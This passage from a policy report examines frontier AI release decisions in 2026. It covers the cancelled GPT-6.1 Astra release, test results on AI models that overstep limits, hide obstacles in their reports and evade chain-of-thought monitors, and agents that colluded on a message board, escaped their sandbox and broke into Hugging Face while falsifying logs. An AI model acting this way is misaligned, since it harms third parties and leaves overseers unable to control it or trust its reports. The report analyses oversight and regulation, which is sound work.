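OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, soon had a model with roughly similar abilities. In February, AISI had estimated that AI systems' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, revising its earlier estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Shah reports that a newer version of Mythos outperformed GPT-5.5 in May, so Anthropic kept a lead, but GPT-5.5 was already on general sale by June. Restriction alone would have kept abilities of roughly this kind scarce for a couple of months.

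Models that anyone can download were further behind. Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best closed models by four months, which would put them level with Mythos Preview in general ability around early August 2026. If the lag is the same for hacking, and AISI's 4.7-month doubling time holds, the longest hacking tasks a downloadable model can handle are a little over half as long as those the best closed model can handle.

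Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has generally published its Kimi models' weights. Kimi could find the same flaws as Fable, but this doesn't mean it had caught up, because models much weaker than Fable could also find them.

A few months' delay can still be valuable if defenders use the time. Suppose a model like Mythos can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software's makers fix 10% of the remaining flaws each week. After the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable, 387 would be left, and after four months about 170. If they fix only 2% a week, over 700 would be left after four months. Anthropic says Glasswing partners have used the models to secure critically important software, but that doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth. The delay does very little for hospitals and factories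 with old equipment that may go years without a fix.

Limits on the model's hacking skills also lasted beyond the nine weeks. Fable gave the public the model's general abilities in June but kept the filters on its hacking skills, and Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted organisations. If rivals impose similar limits, as OpenAI later did on its models' hacking features, dangerous skills stay scarce until downloadable models catch up, not just until a competitor's next launch. So the value of one company's restraint depends a good deal on what its competitors do, as it did in the race models.

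Nobody can observe attacks that didn't happen, so the harm prevented can't be measured directly. The best substitute would be to count the serious flaws that Glasswing partners fixed before other models could find them, and to track how often attackers later tried to exploit those flaws in unpatched systems.

It is also unclear how much restricting Mythos Preview cost Anthropic. The company charged more than twice as much for it as it later did for Fable 5, and in June it was planning to ration Fable on its subscription plans until it had enough computing capacity. If capacity was just as short in April, a general release might not have earned much more than selling to a few partners at a high price. Anthropic may have restricted Mythos Preview purely because of its hacking skills, but we can't tell from this case whether it would have done the same with plenty of spare capacity and a rival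 about to launch.

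## GPT-6.1 Astra: a cancelled release and the model that followed

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a flagship model because the model had exceeded its authority and misreported its work in tests. This is probably the clearest public case of a bad test result stopping a release at a frontier developer. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released a successor that it said was more likely than the model already on sale to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so it is unclear how much the cancellation achieved.

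### What the Critical rating required

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, on 3 September. It was the company's first model to reach Critical, the top level in its safety framework, for cybersecurity. At that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model can use the right tools and access to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

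Some of the evidence came from tests on V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public only recently, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. Astra turned them into working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. It also found and used two flaws that V8's developers didn't know about. OpenAI ran this test on a version of Astra with fewer restrictions than the one it sells to the public.

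A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards, including for the model's use inside the company, but doesn't forbid a release. OpenAI encrypted its saved copies of Astra, limited who could access them, and monitored all of the model's tool use, alerting staff who could shut a task down. It also introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before employees could use it. OpenAI wrote the standard for release and also judged whether it had met it. insider.gr's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company concluded the added safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for a release.

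The first customers were companies in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced security work, such as writing a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. OpenAI planned to let vetted specialists do more, including analysing malicious software and confirming that a suspected flaw is real.

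Anthropic had separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in a similar way. Because such restrictions do little about misalignment, OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever it uses tools for a customer.

### Conflicting evidence about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its limits. One of them used ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to capture a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI chose some of the hardest exercises and planted a second flag in the surrounding test system, which the model was not supposed to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked them, and it captured the real flag in 1.3% of runs. (In its launch post, OpenAI gave Sol's figure as 48%, apparently for the same test.)

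AISI, the British institute that had tested Mythos, got the opposite result. It gave the models simulated security jobs and checked whether they attacked third parties outside the job's scope. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. The models used simulated tools that couldn't affect real systems, and they ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

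| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access limit | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

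Astra may have completed more attacks than Sol partly because it was more skilled. Suppose the two models were equally willing, and each attempted the forbidden attack in 40% of runs. If Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, they would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs, close to the rates AISI found. Astra would then be no worse aligned than Sol, but still more dangerous without safeguards.

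Astra's skill doesn't explain everything AISI saw. According to Financial Express, Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and exceeded them anyway. When the testers told it that anything not specifically listed was off limits, the attacks became much rarer. Astra seems to have respected a limit mainly when someone stated it explicitly, and few customers write instructions that thorough.

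OpenAI's planted-flag test covers a much narrower situation, with two planted targets and exercises that are nearly impossible to solve honestly. OpenAI acknowledges that a score of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in the real world. The company expanded the system card's warnings about its alignment tests six days after the launch.

OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes as it works through a problem. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in those notes. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect less revealing notes rather than better behaviour.

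Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Financial Express reports that when OpenAI told models to change their reasoning in a particular way, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI considers this a bad sign because people who monitor a model's reasoning need to be able to trust it.

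### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped this plan. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* summarises the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Journal. In tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission. It also used external tools when this was unsafe and failed to say accurately what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

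The new model had improved in one respect, showing less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority.

A made-up example shows why the two conflict. Suppose an agent gets stuck on 100 tasks. In 70 there is a legitimate way forward, and in the other 30 it can continue only by doing something it has no permission to do. If it gives up on half of each kind, it finishes 35 tasks properly and oversteps in 15. If training lowers that to 10%, it finishes 63 properly but oversteps in 27. The developer can avoid the extra overstepping only by teaching the agent to tell the two kinds of obstacle apart.

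Training could encourage misreporting in a similar way. If graders score reports of success higher than admissions of failure and don't always check the work, the model learns to leave out failures. This is a plausible cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty, but OpenAI hadn't established the cause when it cancelled the release. Jain said the company would investigate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

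Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the press reports don't describe the bar or how often the model failed. His wording suggests a narrow miss, though OpenAI cancelled the release instead of delaying it, which suggests a larger one. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set the bar in advance or decided after seeing the results, when commercial pressure could more easily have influenced the decision.

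Still, the decision was a clear improvement on the GPT-4o launch, after which OpenAI promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a release. The GPT-6.1 cancellation is good evidence that this promise, or the thinking behind it, had some effect.

GPT-6.1 Astra's release was also easier to cancel. Users liked GPT-4o's flattery, but businesses don't want an agent that acts without permission and then misreports what it did. Many customers would have discovered the problem, and some would have left. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, even if it cared nothing about anyone else. The cancellation is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that its customers loved and that harmed only other people.

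The company Shlegeris imagines, which catches its model trying to escape, faces a harder decision than OpenAI did for two other reasons. Its evidence is a single ambiguous incident, while OpenAI had a set of tests on which the new model did worse than the old one. The imagined company also already depends on its model for most of its research, whereas no customer depended on GPT-6.1 Astra yet and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

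### What OpenAI released on 17 November

GPT-6.2 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra and cheaper to use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut the basic price per token by 20%.

According to passages from the system card quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading people who monitor its chain of thought. OpenAI found that both models had become easier to jailbreak and responded by making them refuse more high-risk requests. It also planned to limit the version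 with the fewest restrictions on hacking to a smaller, separately approved group.

An agent can cause a lot of damage by leaving an obstacle out of its report. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new system and check that every record arrived. The agent can't open one of the old files, so it moves the rest and reports that the job is finished. Every statement in the report may be true, but a manager who relies on it might delete the old system. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this fault "blocker deception". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the test as checking whether a model conceals or misrepresents obstacles that stop it from completing a task.

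A test with that name appeared on 7 October in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's system card for two cheaper models. So the company was measuring the problem almost six weeks before it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which covers a model's ability to help build better AI systems. OpenAI's tests included working out why a research experiment had failed and reducing the time needed to train a small language model. According to thezvi, the model did far better than its predecessors at reducing training time.

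This rating makes the omitted obstacles more worrying. In the same system card, OpenAI warned that a model doing AI research could give researchers misleading accounts of its experiments. The errors might look like ordinary work, pass human review, and weaken the safety measures of later models. A model could cause this without being hostile, for example by failing to report that half of a safety test had crashed.

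### Did the successor have the same fault?

The cancellation looks most successful if we compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI had planned to sell. GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authority and misreported its actions. GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly agentic ones, which suggests OpenAI fixed at least part of the problem with authority. Engadget reports that OpenAI kept the base model for later versions of GPT-6 and planned to use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If this worked, testing stopped a bad launch and led to a better model within two months.

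GPT-6.2 Astra compares less favourably with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra on at least one test.

Claiming to have run a test that you never ran is worse than failing to mention that a test wouldn't run, though both can leave the user with the same false belief. How often each model misleads users also matters. Suppose GPT-6 Astra hides an obstacle in 2% of test runs. If GPT-6.1 Astra did so in 20% and GPT-6.2 Astra does so in 3%, the cancellation removed most of the problem. If the rate was 5% for both later models, the one OpenAI released in November hides obstacles as often as the one it found unacceptable in September.

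The comparisons OpenAI highlighted at launch don't settle this, because they don't show how the cancelled model would have scored. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Some outside evidence supports the more favourable view. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, measured how often models cheat by exploiting gaps in how a task is scored. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of any model, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This result is relevant to one of the two problems that led to the cancellation, because cheating on a score resembles overstepping one's authority. It is weak evidence about whether the model admits to obstacles.

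GPT-6.2 Astra's test awareness makes all these results harder to trust. Thezvi thinks that tests tend to become more misleading with each new model, so a model that only matches its predecessor's scores has got worse. He suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on some biology tests. OpenAI's results showed little improvement over GPT-6 Astra, whereas Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. But different tests often give different results, and SecureBio, another outside group, found both gains and losses.

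A recent OpenAI study found that test awareness doesn't always make a model look better. Models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more in ordinary use than in comparable tests. This may be because a model that recognises an artificial obstacle infers that the tester wants it to find a way round. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in ordinary use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. That gives OpenAI's comparisons some weight, although the study covered warnings and its findings may not apply to honest reporting.

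The tests stopped a launch that OpenAI would otherwise have gone ahead with, and its customers are probably better off for it. But GPT-6.2 Astra was less honest than the model before it, so the company doesn't seem to have a firm rule that a new model must be at least as honest as the last one.

### Why OpenAI could afford to cancel

The delay was short. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and its customers got a new Astra two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on the intended day. OpenAI may not have known in September that the repair would be so quick. But it kept the base model, so it didn't have to start again, and it probably expected the repair to take months at most.

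Going seven weeks without GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI only about $0.35 billion. This rough estimate uses the company's annualised revenue in September, which was almost $50 billion, or about $1 billion a week, and assumes the model would have raised revenue by 5%. The 5% is a guess, and the true cost would be higher if customers left for good. In the release calculation, a selfish developer with $2 billion at stake stopped only if the risk was above 4%. With $0.35 billion at stake, it would stop at any risk above 0.7%, provided that waiting removes the risk.

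OpenAI also had many other products to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old. On 29 September, the day after news of the cancellation, OpenAI added a section to that model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also kept releasing cheaper models. It had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the same card a week earlier, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol replaced GPT-6.1 Sol, which was already on OpenAI's paid plans.

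OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but still released GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers who wanted a cheaper model could upgrade. Those who needed the most capable model had to keep using GPT-6 Astra for a few more weeks. A company with only one product would have lost much more by cancelling it.

OpenAI was under some commercial pressure at the time. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the news, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* points out. OpenAI was also trying to raise money. But it had postponed its stock market listing until the following year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so it had no publicly traded shares that could lose value.

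A bad launch would also have hurt OpenAI more than usual that month. Its agents had attacked another company in July, more incidents were coming to light, and Altman had just called for the industry to slow down. If OpenAI had released a model it knew took unauthorized actions, and the model had then damaged a customer's systems, the company would have struggled to defend itself in court or before Congress.

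A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused training and tool use with its most capable models after a different model got onto the internet during training. That pause might have made an October launch difficult anyway, in which case OpenAI would have had even less to lose by cancelling it.

All this makes the case a weak test of whether safety findings can stop a release under commercial pressure. A stronger test would be a case where the model takes a year to fix, a rival sells an equivalent in the meantime, and the developer has nothing else new to offer.

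### Who else could have stopped the release

OpenAI's own staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company alone decided what to do about them. Outsiders had some influence over its releases, mostly informal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that in June the company started with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, which came after OpenAI had shown officials its plans and what the models could do. The government might have made a similar request about GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would first have had to learn of the problems.

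Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a state court to restrain OpenAI until it accepted independent oversight, but press accounts differ on what he wanted to restrict. Engadget says he wanted to stop the company from training new models without such oversight, while Asianet Newsable says he wanted to stop it from deploying them. An order against deployment would have left OpenAI free to keep using a model like GPT-6.1 Astra internally. OpenAI cancelled the launch without a court order.

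Independent testers had no veto either. AISI's supply-chain results show that outside testers can find problems a developer's tests miss, but GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale after those results became public. OpenAI could respond that AISI had switched off safeguards that the public version has. The strength of that response depends on how reliably those safeguards stop a model from attacking somebody its user never mentioned.

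Outsiders also can't check whether the cancellation happened for the reasons Jain gave. GPT-6.1 Astra might have been too expensive to run, or too little better than GPT-6 Astra to be worth launching. There is no particular evidence for either explanation, and announcing that a model is deceptive would be an odd way to hide either problem. But safety is a flattering reason to give when a company's chief executive is calling for more caution.

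OpenAI could clear up much of this by running the GPT-6.2 tests on the cancelled model and publishing the results, or by letting AISI do so. It would be even more useful to publish, before the next launch, the rate of misreporting at which OpenAI will not release a model. Its staff could then cite that number if another model failed a week before a conference.

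## The Hugging Face attack: harm from a model before release

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule about releases would not have applied to it.

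### What the agents did

An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. On 8 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, the hacking exercises it later adapted to test Astra. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on the research model. OpenAI intended them to work separately and offline. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages anyway, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

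Many of these agents were stuck on impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from this group. The agents looked for a way to pass anyway. They believed an automatic scorer would check how they had found each answer, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. Most already had the answer they needed, and the scorer OpenAI was using didn't check how they had got it, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

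According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems used by customers of two other companies. Then they broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, including login credentials. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

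Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security staff began investigating unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and admitted responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

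Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July, after the agents had caused an outage, the security team made repairs and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

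### What the outside review covered

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, without pay, and received more than a thousand transcripts of what the agents had done. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the three say they point out every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

The agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group learn to cheat. Of the 533 agents active on the message board once the attack was under way, over 90% quickly took part. A few refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical". In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, the reviewers found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The changes were small, but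 they give investigators a reason not to rely on transcripts alone.

The review concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. It didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, or OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack. It is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved, but not about why the company missed the early signs or whether its fixes were adequate.

### Why testing before release isn't enough

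METR had argued in January 2025 that developers and evaluators focused too much on the moment of release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* contrasts AI with cars and toys, which manufacturers can test before sale because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can hurt people who have nothing to do with the company, even if the model has no customers. METR thought this made AI more like dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology, where strict security starts long before use.

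METR described three dangers. Someone could steal the model, even if it were switched off, as long as the company kept the weights. Employees could misuse it, perhaps for ideological reasons, while outsiders didn't know it existed. Or the model itself could pursue unintended goals, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company's control.

The July attack is evidence for the third danger, though in a milder form than METR described. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign they had a lasting plan to escape human control. But they broke into other companies' computers, which supports METR's main point that harm can start inside the developer.

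METR recommended testing models earlier, at least before widespread internal use. Earlier tests alone wouldn't have prevented this attack, because it happened during a test. METR's second recommendation, better monitoring inside the company, would have helped more. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not these evaluations. It says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that system using what it learned from the attack, so the estimate relies partly on hindsight.

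On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". So a model with this fault could be released even under a strict rule that it must pass its release tests.

### What the companies paused

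After these incidents, both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic described what it had stopped in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Who decided the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, work on products | OpenAI, after setting new security and safety requirements |
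| OpenAI, after 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal tool use with its most capable models, until 1 October | Sales of existing models | OpenAI, after testing its own repairs |
| Anthropic, after the incidents it disclosed in July | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, its own hacking tests briefly, and higher-risk training for several weeks | Other training, sales of existing models | Anthropic, after adding monitoring and stricter isolation |

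OpenAI made the first pause both because of the attack and because it had early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. The company itself chose what to stop and when to start again. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government of its plan to delay Astra.

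OpenAI says the work came at "great cost", but doesn't give a total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The pause may also have delayed later products. If a new flagship adds 5% to revenue, as assumed for GPT-6.1 Astra, a two-week delay would cost about $100 million. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout.

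It also had a selfish reason to stop. Its agents had gained administrator access to part of its own cloud systems, which it needed to secure even if it cared nothing about Hugging Face. It might not have paused if the model had threatened only outsiders.

The second pause began 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. On 20 September, a model in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and that staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. This alert may not have been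 top-priority, but the delay suggests the new procedure wasn't yet working well.

OpenAI said it would never resume training that model. Before restarting work on its other models, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents escaped by using flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

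OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks later. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had disclosed several other weaknesses found in a pilot review of its systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

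Anthropic's decision to pause hacking tests was sensible, since the tests had led to break-ins, but a company that keeps training a model while it stops testing knows less about what it is building. Anthropic reduced this problem by pausing the higher-risk training at the same time. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, though some remained on hold until staff could review it or install a better monitor.

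Anthropic also gave up some progress before any of these incidents became public. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after finding that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Developers evidently don't need an attack to slow down, but these sacrifices were limited, and the company expected some of them to improve its models.

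### What anonymous employees told Axios

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reports a wider worry among staff, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

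Sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Researchers and employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's said that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic was prepared to delay or withhold models at its own expense. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson denies that many staff have these doubts.

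Outsiders can't check this anonymous testimony. The two dozen sources are a small fraction of the two companies' thousands of employees, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter about safety. But with that many sources, the story is unlikely to have come from one disgruntled person, and the July attack makes their concern about control easier to believe. The account is good evidence that a serious dispute exists, but much weaker evidence about how many employees share the doubts or what executives will do.

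IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Democratic Representative Greg Casar's response that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Sworn testimony backed by test results would settle more than another anonymous article.

### Does keeping a model internal make it safer?

Mills describes one proposal in which companies would stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only in-house. This would clearly reduce misuse by the public, because criminals couldn't sign up for the models or study them for ways around their filters. The companies could still sell products made with the models' help.

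Withholding a model from release does much less about misalignment, and it could even increase that danger if the company uses the model internally without the protections it gives customers. After the attack, OpenAI used ExploitGym to test those protections and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce the model's tendency to compromise surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. At that ratio, unprotected internal use would lead to about as many attacks as protected customer use involving 100 times as many tasks. Ordinary office work probably leads to less cheating than impossible hacking exercises do, so the real ratio may be smaller. Still, limiting a model to a small number of internal users gives little assurance of safety if their agents work without safeguards.

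An internal model can also affect people outside the company. OpenAI said its staff told an unreleased model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The model got around its restrictions and published the results on GitHub instead, because the public instructions for the exercise asked participants to post there. No harm followed, but the company's decision to keep the model private had not prevented it from acting in public.

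METR acknowledges that secrecy has some security value, because thieves are less likely to look for a model they have never heard of. But secrecy also prevents outside testers from examining the model, and the public may never learn what it can do. Commercial pressure also remains, because if a model speeds up the company's research, executives have a reason to keep using it even after they decide it is too dangerous to sell.

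How much keeping a model internal reduces the risk therefore depends on what the company does with it. If the company stores it under strong security and nobody uses it, most of the risk apart from theft is gone. But much of the danger may remain, unseen by outsiders, if thousands of agents use the model to write code and train its successor.

### Duties that would have to start earlier

A rule meant to prevent another July attack would have to apply during training and testing. The developer would need to protect the weights from the start and monitor any capable model that uses tools, including during evaluations. Testers who turn off a model's filters can still watch it and stop the test. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools.

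Someone would also need clear authority to stop a run, and deciding who may restart it is harder. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in early July after repairs that hadn't fixed the underlying problem, and the attack began within days. If someone outside the team had needed to approve the restart, they might have asked how the agents had caused the outage and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI already had records of similar behaviour from May. Since the attack, the company has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve its restart. It has also promised to slow or stop developing systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, but OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

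A duty to report incidents would also have to apply before release. A deadline for telling victims would have done little for Hugging Face, since OpenAI didn't know about the attack until after Hugging Face had announced it. A duty to report the May incidents to an outside authority might have brought help six weeks earlier. But if developers had to report every unexpected connection to the internet, officials could miss the serious cases, and staff would have a reason not to look too closely. OpenAI has already told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents as a result of its own review. A sensible rule might require a report whenever an agent enters someone else's system or repeatedly gets around the same restriction.

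METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents. According to The Decoder, the researchers would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, which the July reviewers did not do. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests starting with a narrower one to establish the basic facts. If a developer had to wait for even the narrower investigation before restarting, it would have less freedom to choose a date that suited its launch schedule.

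Each of these duties would take up the developer's time or computing power, which gives it a reason to do the minimum. Enforcement would also be harder than for a release, which is public, because outsiders learn of a training run only if the company or an employee reports it. METR therefore recommended much stronger protection for whistleblowers. The people who spoke to Axios anonymously could then take their evidence to someone with the power to act on it, without risking their jobs.

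## Laws in Europe and the United States that can block a release

A duty to monitor a model, report an incident or halt a training run binds a developer only if some authority can enforce it. By early December 2026, the European Union had gone furthest in creating such an authority. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can tell a company to take an AI model off the European market and fine it for refusing, but there is no public sign that it had used this power on a frontier model. In the United States, the California and New York legislatures passed bills that would have banned some releases. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York removed the ban before its law took effect.

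### What each law allows

Once an authority learns of a dangerous test result, it might have someone independent check the developer's work, fine the developer, or stop the release. The state laws that survived mostly help officials and the public learn of dangers. Under these laws, developers can be fined for breaking rules on disclosure and safety procedures, but not for releasing a dangerous model.

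| Law | Trigger | Power or duty | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission wants to check compliance | Request documents and information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
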